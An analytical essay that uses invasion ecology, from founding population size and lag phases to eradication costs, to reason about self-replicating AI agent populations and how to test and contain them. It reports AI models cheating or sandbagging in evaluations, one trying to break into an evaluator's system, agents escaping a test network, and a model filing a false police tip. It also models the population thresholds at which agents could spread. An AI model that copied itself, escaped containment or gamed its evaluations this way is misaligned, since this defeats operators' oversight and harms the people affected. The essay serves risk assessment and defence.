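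A test will understate a model's ability to copy itself if the model deliberately underperforms, and overstate it if the model cheats. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, too, only as a research category. UK AISI has counted attempts at cheating in its tests and treats the totals as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some. In one test that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. An assessor who saw only the final score would have missed this attempt, which was more worrying than the score.

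Watching agents in real use could make up for some of this, but that is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The most dependable substitute is to give more weight to facts the agent can't disguise. Without running the agent, an assessor can check whether its weights are public, whether it has a payment account and whether its memory persists between tasks. To test whether the operator can stop every copy, testers can start some copies on machines the operator doesn't know about and time how long the operator takes to find them.

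## Does the number of copies released change the outcome?

The more individuals of an introduced species people release, the more likely the species is to establish itself, and the increase from 10 to 100 matters most. For AI agents, the effect of the number released depends mainly on whether the agents help each other spread. If they do, a large group could sustain itself even though a small group of the same agents would die out.

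### Why small founding populations die out

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that people release into an area. In *Parsing propagule pressure*, Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018) divide it into the number of separate releases and the average number of individuals per release.

A small population can die out by chance even if its members leave enough offspring on average for it to grow. If a plant reproduces without a partner and leaves an average of 1.2 offspring, with the number varying at random (following a Poisson distribution), the descendants of a single plant have a 69% chance of dying out. With ten plants, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.69^10, or about 2%.

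Low numbers can also make it harder for each individual to survive and reproduce. Animals may fail to find a mate, and those that feed or defend themselves in groups lose that advantage. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies in a Bayesian meta-analysis that allowed the true effect to differ between studies. On average, larger releases succeeded more often in every subset of the data. Eleven of the studies were experiments with raw data on which founding populations survived. In these, a tenfold increase in founders raised the odds of establishment about 11-fold (plausible range 7 to 18.5), and the number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100. If 10 founders have a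 25% chance of establishing, this gives 100 founders a 79% chance and 1,000 founders a 98% chance. The paper therefore advises cutting releases to single figures, or to zero.

Moulton and Cropper argued in 2019 that 832 bird introductions showed no effect of release size on establishment. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same data and found a strong effect. One of the original analyses had covered only releases of 2 to 10 birds, and success is low across that whole range. Other factors also matter, and even a very large release fails in an unsuitable place. In the reanalysis, release size explained about 12% of the variation in success, while release size, type of bird and location together explained 48%.

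The range of 10 to 100 comes from experiments on animals, so it is weak evidence about agents. The effect is weaker in plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner, as agents can. Bad luck could still end a small release of agents. Releasing ten instead of one makes it much more likely that some survive only if the agents fail independently, and a single security update might stop all ten.

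### Allee effects

An Allee effect occurs when individuals do better as their numbers rise from a low level. If the effect is weak, a small population still grows, but more slowly than a larger one. If it is strong, a population shrinks when it is below a critical size or density and grows when it is above it.

The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, has a strong Allee effect in North America. Females of the European strain can't fly, adults live only a few days, and males have to find the females by scent, so where moths are sparse, too many females never mate. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) uses catches from 1996 to 2008 in traps along the edge of the moth's range. In 10 of 12 years, denser populations were more likely to persist than sparser ones of similar area.

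In all 12 years, moths in smaller patches were more likely to die out. A small patch has a lot of edge for its size, and moths at the edge wander off to places where they are too sparse to breed. For most of the patches, the critical area, at which half the populations died out within a year, was between 1 and 100 square kilometres.

An Allee effect also changes whether it's safer to release a given number all at once or in batches. Koontz and colleagues put 20 flour beetles into each of many new habitats, either together or in two, four or five batches. The beetles generally established more often when they were split into more, smaller batches. Simulations by Drolet and Locke gave the same result without an Allee effect, but with one, a few large releases led to establishment more often. Releasing agents in small batches would therefore reduce the risk only if agents tend to die out below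 some threshold number and each batch is gone before the next arrives.

### A threshold for AI agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka worked out how such a threshold could arise among agents. They count "units", which are active AI systems that can help add more units. Each unit includes its model, tools, memory and computing budget. A copied weights file or a hijacked machine doesn't count until it is used to run such a system, and an agent and the subagents it directs count as one unit. An existing agent that joins the group also counts, even though nothing was copied.

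The model has four main quantities:

- *N* is the number of units.
- κ (kappa) is the number of units added per existing unit when an attempt succeeds.
- μ (mu) is the share of existing units lost in the time one attempt takes, for instance because somebody shuts them down or their money runs out.
- The success probability is *q* for a unit acting alone and *p*(*N*) for *N* units acting together.

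Suppose first that the units don't collaborate. Each makes its own attempt, so the population gains κ*qN* units on average and loses μ*N*. The net change is *N*(κ*q* − μ), which is positive when *q* is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds one unit and a fifth of the units disappear during an attempt, the population grows when more than a fifth of attempts succeed. Its size makes no difference, because doubling *N* doubles both gains and losses. (A small population that ought to grow can still die out by bad luck, which an equation for averages leaves out.)

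Now suppose all the units work on one joint attempt, and success adds κ*N* units. The net change is *N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ), so the population grows when *p*(*N*) > μ/κ. The required success rate is the same as before, but a larger group is now more likely to reach it.

To say how much more likely, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths to explore, and each extra step is assumed to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If the units divide the search between them and pool what they find, the chance of failure falls as a power of their number:

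*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β)

Here *p*_ref is the success rate that testers measured with a reference group of *N*_ref units, and β (beta) is the "collaboration gain". Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref × [(1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. The required rate is 0.20, so the group would shrink. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, the threshold for growth is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The population would look harmless in the laboratory's test of 16, although 500 of the same agents could grow in number.

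The threshold is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.025 instead of 0.035 | about 1,780 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 | about 86 |
| A single unit succeeds 5% of the time instead of 0.8% | about 136 |
| Required success rate of 0.15 instead of 0.20 | about 82 |
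| Required success rate of 0.30 | about 21,000 |
| Required success rate of 0.40 | about 1.7 million |

In the last row, defenders remove agents twice as fast as in the example. Each doubling in the number of agents helps the group so little that it needs thousands of times as many to offset the faster removal. Faster removal would therefore do far more good than the same proportional cut in the number released.

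Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that any current population of agents is near a threshold. Its closest parallel in nature may be the bark beetle. In the simulations from *Dispersal variability and associated population-level consequences in tree-killing bark beetles*, overcoming a tree's defences takes between 30 and 200 beetles, depending on the tree, and smaller groups fail and die.

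### How much do agents gain from numbers?

Nobody has published a test of how group size affects agents' success at adding further agents. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on writing working attacks for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results at five levels of reasoning effort and found collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069. In their example, that range alone would put the threshold between 88 and about 1,780. Each fit has only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the exercise only as a consistency check.

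Microsoft has tested far larger groups, though on ordinary software projects. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc from scratch, without internet access. The share of tests the new program passed rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. In the formula, this corresponds to a collaboration gain of about 0.06 up to 128 agents and about 0.04 from 128 to 1,024, so the benefit of adding agents shrank somewhat faster than in the model. The benefit was also uneven between one agent and 128. Across five difficult programs, the average pass rate was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight and 28.8% with 128.

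Other research has found that teams often do no better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with up to four agents, and found that using a team had an average effect close to zero. The best teams outperformed a single agent by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions at once. The worst performed 70% below a single agent in a planning game, where each step depended on the one before. Some teams in that game had one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could easily see both.

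This counts against the model less than it seems to, because Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, whereas each new unit in a growing population brings its own computing power. But their distinction between parallel and sequential tasks still matters. A group can look for weaknesses in many servers at once, but breaking into one server, moving a model there and starting it have to happen in order.

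Agents may also cooperate poorly. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found that several capable models withheld information from other agents even when they were instructed to help and had nothing to lose by helping. A small reward for sharing helped. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that models performed worse in pairs on tasks each could do alone, and that simple changes to the prompt reduced the problem. It would be unwise to rely on a weakness that is so easy to fix, especially as the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a message board without anyone telling them to.

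### What could stop a large group from growing

The threshold depends on the assumption that one joint success adds units in proportion to the size of the whole group. That could be true if the agents found a flaw in software that millions of machines run, since every agent could then use it. But if they broke into a single server with room for ten more agents, success would add ten units whether the group had 20 members or 2,000. The larger group would lose more units and gain hardly any more, so its size would be a disadvantage.

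The model also has no limit on computing power. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2 in the example, and the available machines can take at most 1,000 new units after each success, a group above the threshold would level off at about 1,120 units. If the machines could take only 400, no group of any size would grow. Such a limit seems likely for agents that run large models, because few servers on the open internet have the right chips.

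The share of agents lost probably also rises with population size. Crawley and Tanaka assume this share is constant but note that larger populations may be easier to detect. In their example, each doubling of the group raises its chance of success by only about two percentage points, from 10% at 16 units to 12% at 32 and 20% at 463. If each doubling also made the group conspicuous enough to raise the required success rate by more than two points, a group that started below that rate would never reach it by growing. If all the agents depend on one company's hosted model, the company can remove the whole population at once. A constant rate of loss is more plausible for agents that run open models on scattered machines.

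Crowding could have a similar effect. In one variant of the model, coordination becomes so difficult in large groups that only populations of about 761 to 2,610 agents grow. But this assumes the agents can't divide into smaller groups.

The equation can also mislead when everything depends on one joint attempt, because it describes average growth. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a group of 1,000 succeeds 22% of the time and then grows by 80%. The other 78% of the time it shrinks by 20%. The average size rises by about 2% per attempt, but only because a few lucky groups become very large. A typical group shrinks by about 4% per attempt and would need nearly 7,800 units before it could expect to grow. In ecology, *Pushed beyond the brink* similarly shows mathematically that random changes in the environment can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. Agents could reduce the role of luck by making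 many separate attempts, but each attempt would then have fewer agents behind it.

Most of these corrections make growth harder than the basic model implies. But a test of 16 agents still isn't a good guide to how 10,000 would behave, because nobody has measured any of the quantities involved at that scale.

### Can testers enlarge a population without releasing it?

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a developer would deploy more agents in steps, measure at each step how their abilities change with numbers, and stay below the estimated threshold. The developer would repeat the estimate for every new model, since the threshold is lower for more capable agents. They also propose "ecological red teaming", in which testers would look for conditions under which a group of agents could grow. Testers would measure how the group's success at hacking or copying itself changes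 with size, how many agents the captured computers could support, and how quickly defenders shut agents down.

Existing tests of agent groups mostly keep the number of agents fixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for instance, covers problems such as collusion and sabotage, and acknowledges much uncertainty about what happens at scale. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published cybersecurity results cover groups of at most 16.

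Small tests can't locate the threshold precisely. If testers run a group of 16 agents 100 times and record ten successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. That range would put the threshold between roughly 40 and 1,900, even if testers knew every other number exactly. Comparing groups of 16 and 32 agents would hardly help, because testers would need about 3,300 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference in the example. Comparing 16 with 256 would take about 270 runs at each size, which is a good reason to test large groups.

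Testers can measure a large group's success rate without letting it grow. They could put 256 agents on a closed network with copies of real systems, record whether the agents manage to start another unit, and delete that unit before it does anything. They can't learn from this test how much computing power the agents would find outside, or how fast defenders there would remove them. Measuring those directly would require a release, but records of criminal networks of hijacked computers would give a rougher estimate at much less risk.

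The agents could break out of the closed network. If larger groups are better at breaking into computers, they are also better at escaping from a test, and OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs in July 2026. Revealing the threshold takes a group large enough to cross it if the group escapes. Testers should therefore check that the containment can hold the largest planned group before running it, and halt the test if smaller groups find any unintended channel. The test becomes a release once the operator can no longer stop every agent, however many agents are involved.

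Pacing also requires deciding which agents to count. The risk depends on how many agents can reach each other, including through shared services that the developer has overlooked. A company may run a million agents for customers, but if those agents can't exchange messages or files, they amount to a million groups of one. Keeping agents apart could therefore lower the risk as much as deploying fewer of them, with less inconvenience to customers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do either, because it doesn't control how many agents people run on the model or whether those agents communicate.

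## Why do some introductions look harmless for years?

About a third of the introduced plants that botanists have tracked stayed scarce for years after establishing themselves, then began to spread quickly. Ecologists call this quiet period the lag phase. AI agents could also have a lag phase, though probably a much shorter one. It could end as soon as someone publishes a better model.

### Why a population stays small, or only seems to

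Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens note in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* (2015) that direct evidence linking a particular lag to a particular cause is rare. Lags have several plausible causes, and some apparent lags are only periods when people didn't notice the spread.

In the simplest case, neither the species nor its surroundings change. A population that grows at a constant percentage rate adds few individuals at first, and nobody notices it until it is large. Sahara mustard seems to have spread through the south-western United States in this way. *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion* draws on 2,915 location records and finds no lag. The plant's recorded range grew at a nearly constant percentage rate, which implies that it doubled about every 3.7 years. On a chart with a linear scale, the early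 decades of such growth look flat. Some ecologists call this a lag "inherent" in exponential growth, but Hyndman and colleagues reject that description because the growth rate never changes. They are right about the biology, but a land manager who can see only large populations will be as surprised as if there had been a lag.

When records are few, a real lag is hard to distinguish from growth at a constant rate. Tropical soda apple, a prickly weed, had invaded seven countries before the 1970s, nine by 1980 and 36 by 2010. *World Spread of Tropical Soda Apple (Solanum viarum) under Global Change* treats the years before 1980 as the lag phase. After 1980 the number of countries doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, the plant would have reached about four new countries in the 1970s. It reached two, but a shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in five.

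Some populations do stay small until their surroundings change. Lenda and colleagues (2012), whom Hyndman and colleagues cite, studied a non-native walnut in Europe that became invasive when an animal that spreads its seeds grew more common and people abandoned land. Plants can also spread to places with better conditions. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) reports that purple star-thistle in Australia grew in a different climate after its lag than during it. Feathertop Rhodes grass, however, began spreading faster there without such a change.

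A species can also evolve after it arrives. An American cordgrass reached southern England in the early nineteenth century and crossed with a native one. The hybrid was sterile, but late in the century its chromosomes doubled, producing a fertile new species that spread quickly along the coast. The new species also had the longest lag of any plant that Robeck and colleagues analysed on New Zealand's North Island, 48 years from its first record there in 1937. Its earlier evolution in England can't explain that delay. In most other cases, adaptation is only a guess. The goatgrass *Aegilops tauschii* spread slowly for 30 to 40 years after reaching China, then broke out in 2000. *Assessing risk from invasive alien plants in China* mentions adaptation and environmental change as possible reasons, but also says that records of the grass rose as people became more aware of invasive plants.

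Sometimes an apparent lag is the time between a failed introduction and a later one that succeeded. Starlings established themselves in New York after earlier releases had failed, so counting from the first release gives a delay that no surviving population went through. Later arrivals can also help a surviving population. *Genetic Bottlenecks in Time and Space* explains that they add numbers and genetic diversity and make mates easier to find, which matters most to a population held back by an Allee effect.

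Finally, an apparent lag may come from gaps in the records. Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, seems to have grown on New Zealand's South Island for 92 years before it spread. But the evidence is 50 dried specimens, and nobody collected any for more than six decades. There was a lag if the grass was rare during those decades, but the lag disappeared when Hyndman and colleagues assumed instead that nobody had looked.

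### How many lags are real?

The best-known estimates of long delays come from the ecologist Ingo Kowarik, who compared planting records with later records of wild plants for woody species brought to Brandenburg, the region around Berlin. On average, trees first appeared in the wild 170 years after people began to plant them, and shrubs after 131 years. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, points out that the true dates of introduction and escape are often unknown, and that decades can pass between published lists of wild plants. Kowarik also measured the time from cultivation to escape, whereas the lag phase proper starts once a population is established. Daehler's own evidence, from experimental plantings in Hawaii, showed short lags.

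Other researchers use herbaria, collections of dried plants labelled with a date and place. If botanists collect more specimens of a plant each year, it may be spreading. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, fitted a model with a slow phase followed by a fast one to records from New Zealand, and Larkin (2012) used the same approach in the upper Midwest of the United States. Both studies found lags in most of their data.

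Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed both sets of records and found far fewer. The earlier studies had fitted curves to the running total of specimens. Each year's total carries over the errors of all the years before it, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The curves that fitted best also implied that botanists would eventually stop collecting the plant altogether. The reanalysis used the number of specimens collected each year instead:

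expected specimens in year *t* = *N*(*t*) × exp(*f*(*t*))

*N*(*t*) is the number of specimens of all alien plants that botanists collected that year, so the formula allows for busier and quieter periods of collecting. The function *f*(*t*) describes how common the plant itself is. If *f*(*t*) stays flat for some years and then rises, the flat part counts as a lag. Robeck and colleagues applied this method to nine regions.

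| Records | Method | Series with a lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 191 series | Running totals (Aikio and colleagues) | at least 95% | – |
| The same | Yearly counts (Hyndman and colleagues) | 28% | 25 years |
| The same | Yearly counts, leaving out years with no specimens | 12% | 39 years |
| Upper Midwest, 257 series | Running totals (Larkin) | 77% | 47 years |
| The same | Yearly counts (Hyndman and colleagues) | 40% | 33 years |
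| The same | Yearly counts, leaving out years with no specimens | 25% | 37 years |
| Nine regions, 5,711 series | Yearly counts (Robeck and colleagues) | 35% | 40 years |

The lower figures are more believable, but they could be too high or too low. The newer method can show a lag where there was none. For example, it estimates a 52-year lag in Australia for sea rocket, a coastal plant, although botanists were already collecting it from Western Australia to Victoria during that time. Mesgaran worked on both studies that use the method, so the second isn't an independent check on it.

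However, the method counts a plant still in its lag phase as having no lag, because *f*(*t*) hasn't risen yet. Robeck and colleagues also left out more than half of the 12,538 series they began with. The method needs at least 15 records, and plants that are still scarce are the most likely to have fewer. The 35% therefore describes lags that have ended, and is of little use for estimating how many plants are still in their lag phase.

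Lags are hard to predict, even from a species' record elsewhere. Of 1,292 species established in more than one of the nine regions, 12% had a lag in every region where they were established, 30% had no lag in any of them, and 58% had a lag in only some. Some lags are also extremely long. Botanists first recorded sycamore in the United Kingdom in 1613, and its estimated lag is 320 years.

A change of climate may have ended many of these lags. Among 553 plants with enough records, 81% grew in a measurably different climate once they started to spread. Robeck and colleagues checked whether this was just an effect of having more records by splitting the histories of plants without a lag into an early and a late part. The climate those plants grew in shifted less, which supports the explanation, though they don't rule out sampling problems.

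### Harm that past introductions have already committed a country to

Because of lags, a country will get more weeds from the plants it has already let in. Ecologists call these future weeds the invasion debt. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* estimates such a debt when it forecasts that thousands more of the alien plants already in Australia will become weeds.

Introduced plants can take centuries to reach their full distribution. Slides from UFZ, a German environmental research centre, give estimates of 145 to 166 years for Germany and 177 to 351 years for Britain. The British range is wide because two regression methods gave different results on the same data.

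It's also hard to tell whether a place with few invaders has an invasion debt or is resistant. *Ancient and recent alien species in temperate forests* considers this problem in the lowland forests of eastern Austria. These forests might have few alien plants because such plants do badly there, or because forest invasions are so slow that most have barely begun. Similarly, the absence of any known self-sustaining population of AI agents could mean that such agents do badly or that their spread has barely begun.

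An open-weight model that fails at self-replication today will still be available when somebody writes better software to run agents on it. The number of dangerous agents that people could build may therefore rise even if nobody publishes a new model.

### How long before anyone notices?

Suppose somebody releases 10 units of a species or an agent, and nobody notices until there are 10,000. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. A weed that doubles every two years would take 20 years, and agents that double every ten days would take 100 days. In general:

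time to detection = doubling time × log₂(detection level / starting number)

Ten days is an illustrative figure, but Zhou and Freeman expect a population of agents on cheap household devices to double within days.

Detecting 1,000 units instead of 10,000 would give people 3.3 more doublings of warning, which is more than six years for the weed but 33 days for the agents. People would also have to respond to the agents much faster. In the 30 days after detection at 10,000 units, the weed would increase by about 3%, while the agents would increase eightfold, to 80,000. *Weed risk assessment* argues that weeds' lag phases are often long enough for people to find them early, but agents would leave far less time.

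Even a company with complete records can be slow to find out what its agents have done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

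Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the false tip and similar cases had minimal impact. Nothing was spreading, and the tip matters here mainly because of the 81-day delay. In that time, agents that doubled every ten days would multiply about 270-fold, from 10 to about 2,700.

The delay came partly from the order in which Anthropic searched. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and only later widened the search to less serious behaviour. That order was sensible, but it meant that Anthropic reviewed ordinary web tasks late. One of the more serious cases, a break-in in January 2026, went unnoticed even longer. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only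 in August. In both cases the evidence was on the company's own computers, whereas evidence of an agent running on hijacked devices would be spread among owners with no reason to look for it.

### What could end a lag for AI agents

The release of a better open-weight model is the most obvious change that could let a harmless-looking agent start to spread. An agent that can move its instructions and memory to another model might fail to copy itself for months, then succeed in the week a stronger model appears. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that some companies get close to the best models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and then release the result without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this. It estimates that its new defences have cut the data these companies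 collect by 90% to 99%, which may delay such models but doesn't affect those already published.

Cheaper computing power could have the same effect without any new model. Running one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model costs about $25 to $50 a day, so an agent that earned $20 a day would lose money on every copy. If the price fell to $10 a day, the same agent could pay for itself and one successor, and its population could grow.

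New payment and identity services could remove another obstacle. Android Authority reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number while uploading malicious software during a hacking test. A service that gave agents phone numbers or bank accounts without involving a person would help many honest businesses, but it would also help an agent trying to rent a server.

Other people can also add the missing tool. A programmer who publishes an easy way for agents to set up models on unfamiliar hardware may never have heard of the agent that later uses it. Similarly, the people who abandoned land did not intend to help the walnut spread.

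None of these is adaptation in the biological sense. A useful mutation starts in one individual and takes generations to become common, whereas a new model is available at once to every agent that can switch to it. The closest equivalent is in Anthropic's experiments, where agents left notes that made later copies better at setting up a model. A developer may not foresee that kind of improvement, but model releases and price cuts are usually public and dated, so a developer can plan to reassess an agent when they happen.

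### What a quiet period can rule out

A quiet period rules out fast, steady growth. For an assumed release of 10 units, the table shows the shortest doubling time that would have kept the population below the detection level throughout that period.

| Quiet period | Detection at 100 units | Detection at 1,000 units | Detection at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 days | 4.5 days | 3 days |
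| 90 days | 27 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| 1 year | 110 days | 55 days | 37 days |

If people can detect a population only once it reaches 10,000 units, 90 days without a detection do not rule out a population that doubles every two weeks and will reach that size after about 140 days. If they can detect 100 units, the same 90 days provide almost as much evidence as nine months would with the 10,000-unit threshold. Better detection can therefore replace much of the waiting.

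A long quiet period is also mild evidence that a species will do little harm. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) used more than 130 years of New Zealand nursery catalogues to compare ornamental plants that had escaped from cultivation. Those that invaded natural areas had generally escaped sooner than the others. But this is only a tendency, and people may give it too much weight. Mesgaran told UC Davis that the longer a plant is dormant, the more likely people are to ignore it.

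The table's figures hold only while conditions stay the same. If an agent runs for ninety days without incident and a better open model then appears, those ninety days are very weak evidence about the next ninety. A developer should therefore reassess an agent when something relevant changes, as well as at fixed intervals.

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model appears that is clearly better at hacking or at setting up other models | Whether the agent can copy itself using that model |
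| The price of running a capable model falls sharply | Whether an agent can earn more than a successor costs |
| A new service offers agents money, accounts or phone numbers | Whether the agent can get computing power without a person's approval |
| Popular agent software gains lasting memory, new tools or links between agents | Success at the whole sequence, including in larger groups |
| Somebody finds an unauthorised copy, or keys and code that an agent left behind | How long it went unnoticed, and what else the same search would have missed |

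A sudden rise in reported incidents should also prompt a reassessment, but it doesn't prove that agents are spreading. If a company reviews ten times as many transcripts as before, it will probably find more incidents even if its agents' behavior hasn't changed. Investigators can allow for this by dividing the number of incidents by the amount of searching, as Hyndman and colleagues did with plants, but only if companies publish how much they searched. Rijo notes that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

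## When is eradication worth attempting, and when only containment?

Eradication is usually worth attempting while a spreading population is small. Eradicating a large one costs far more and fails more often, so containment is often the better choice unless the damage would be exceptional. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, except that agents built on an open-weight model can always come back, because nobody can recall the weights.

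### What eradication requires

Eradication means removing every individual from an area and leaving no source that could restart the population. Containment means continually working to keep a population within limits without removing it. *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002) lists the standard conditions for eradication. Managers need a proper plan and the commitment to finish it. Their methods have to put every individual at risk and remove individuals faster than the survivors can replace them. Managers also have to stop the species from coming back.

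Public support often matters too. In Italy, animal ethicists prevented the eradication of a small population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout expect that controlling the squirrels will kill many more of them over the years than eradication would have.

Eradication requires reaching every individual, and repeated sweeps can't make up for those that are out of reach. Suppose trappers start with 10,000 animals that don't breed during the campaign, and each sweep catches 99% of the remaining animals that traps can reach. If traps can reach all of them, an average of 0.01 animals remain after three sweeps, so the trappers have almost certainly finished. But if 1% of the animals live where no trap can reach them, 100 will survive however many sweeps the trappers make.

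Plants are harder to eradicate than mammals, largely because of their seeds. The New Zealand Department of Conservation notes that seeds may survive in the soil for a long time and that nobody can detect them until they germinate. Rats have no dormant stage. By 2002, New Zealand was clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first islands it had cleared about 40 years earlier.

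A method by Panetta and Timmins helps managers choose between possible targets. According to EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), managers first ask whether the social and political setting is suitable, whether they can prevent immigration, whether control will work everywhere the weed grows, whether the benefits justify the cost, and whether the money will last to the end. A single "no" rules out eradication. Widely cultivated plants fail at the first question, since many people want to keep them. For the remaining weeds, managers estimate the effort:

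effort = *A* × (*L* + *D* + *B* + *C*)

*A* is the area the weed is scattered over. The other letters are scores for logistics, difficulty of detection, biology (such as how long seeds live) and the number of treatments needed. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* (Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz, 2022) has since combined 24 such factors in one scoring system. In the simpler formula, doubling the area doubles the effort. Records from California suggest that effort grows more slowly, but still fast enough to make large infestations very expensive.

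### How success and cost change with area

The Californian records come from a chapter by Rejmánek and Pitcairn in Veitch and Clout's volume. They cover 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the state's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn counted an infestation as eradicated once nobody had found a plant there for three years in a row. The table converts the work hours they reported into dollars at their rate of $96 an hour, which includes salaries, transport, herbicides and equipment.

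| Area when first measured | Eradicated | Average cost if eradicated | Average cost so far if unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 of 15 (87%) | $6,000 | $17,000 |
| 0.1–1 hectare | 3 of 7 (43%) | $17,000 | $27,000 |
| 1.1–100 hectares | 5 of 14 (36%) | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 3 of 13 (23%) | $177,000 | $1.65 million |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 of 4 | – | $4.1 million |

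Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that professionals can usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare, and that success above 1,000 hectares is very unlikely with realistic resources. The conclusion about small infestations depends mostly on the tiniest patches, which account for 13 of the 16 successes below one hectare. The conclusion about large ones is based on four infestations, none of which had been eradicated. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 53%, and some of the unfinished projects may yet succeed.

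The three successes above 100 hectares are less impressive than their size suggests, because in each, the plants that needed treatment covered less than one hectare in total, scattered over a much larger area. That probably explains why they cost about a ninth as much as the unfinished projects of the same size. Higher spending doesn't seem to explain the successes, because unfinished projects had used more work on average than completed ones in every size class that had both.

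A later analysis, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), covers many more kinds of organism. It examined 173 campaigns worldwide against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. The success rate was 66.7% for areas below 4,905 hectares and 32.5% for larger ones, though only 100 of the campaigns had a recorded area. Statistical software chose that threshold because it best separated successes from failures, so it is no more a natural boundary than 1,000 hectares is.

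Campaigns also tended to succeed if they began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection. In the larger areas, 46.6% of the campaigns that started within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15.2% of those that started later. The quick starters may also have been better funded and more motivated, which could explain some of the difference. Pluess and colleagues couldn't check this because few campaigns had kept usable records of funding or motivation. They also counted campaigns still under way in 2009 as failures, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

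Eradication succeeded most often in greenhouses (91.7%). A greenhouse is small and enclosed, and its owner loses money every day the pest remains. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, a more recent paper on invasive plants, also found that eradication became less likely as infestations grew larger and denser, and much less likely on steep slopes.

### One seaweed, two outcomes

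According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Battle to Stop Spread of Exotic Seaweed*, the aquarium seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* escaped into the Mediterranean in 1984, probably from an aquarium, and grew into underwater forests that drove away sea life and harmed tourism. The biologist Andrew Cohen told the newspaper that it had spread so widely there that eradication was unlikely ever to succeed.

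In 2000, people found the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* in two places in southern California, Agua Hedionda Lagoon and Huntington Harbour. Government agencies and local groups announced its eradication in a July 2006 news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006). The campaign took six years and cost more than $7 million, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Report Sightings of Caulerpa*.

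All of the seaweed in both the Mediterranean and California was male and came from a single parent plant, so genetic differences can't explain the contrast. Early detection is the obvious explanation, but geography must have helped too. Divers can search all of an enclosed lagoon, which is hardly possible in an open sea bordered by many countries. We can't tell from two cases how much each factor contributed.

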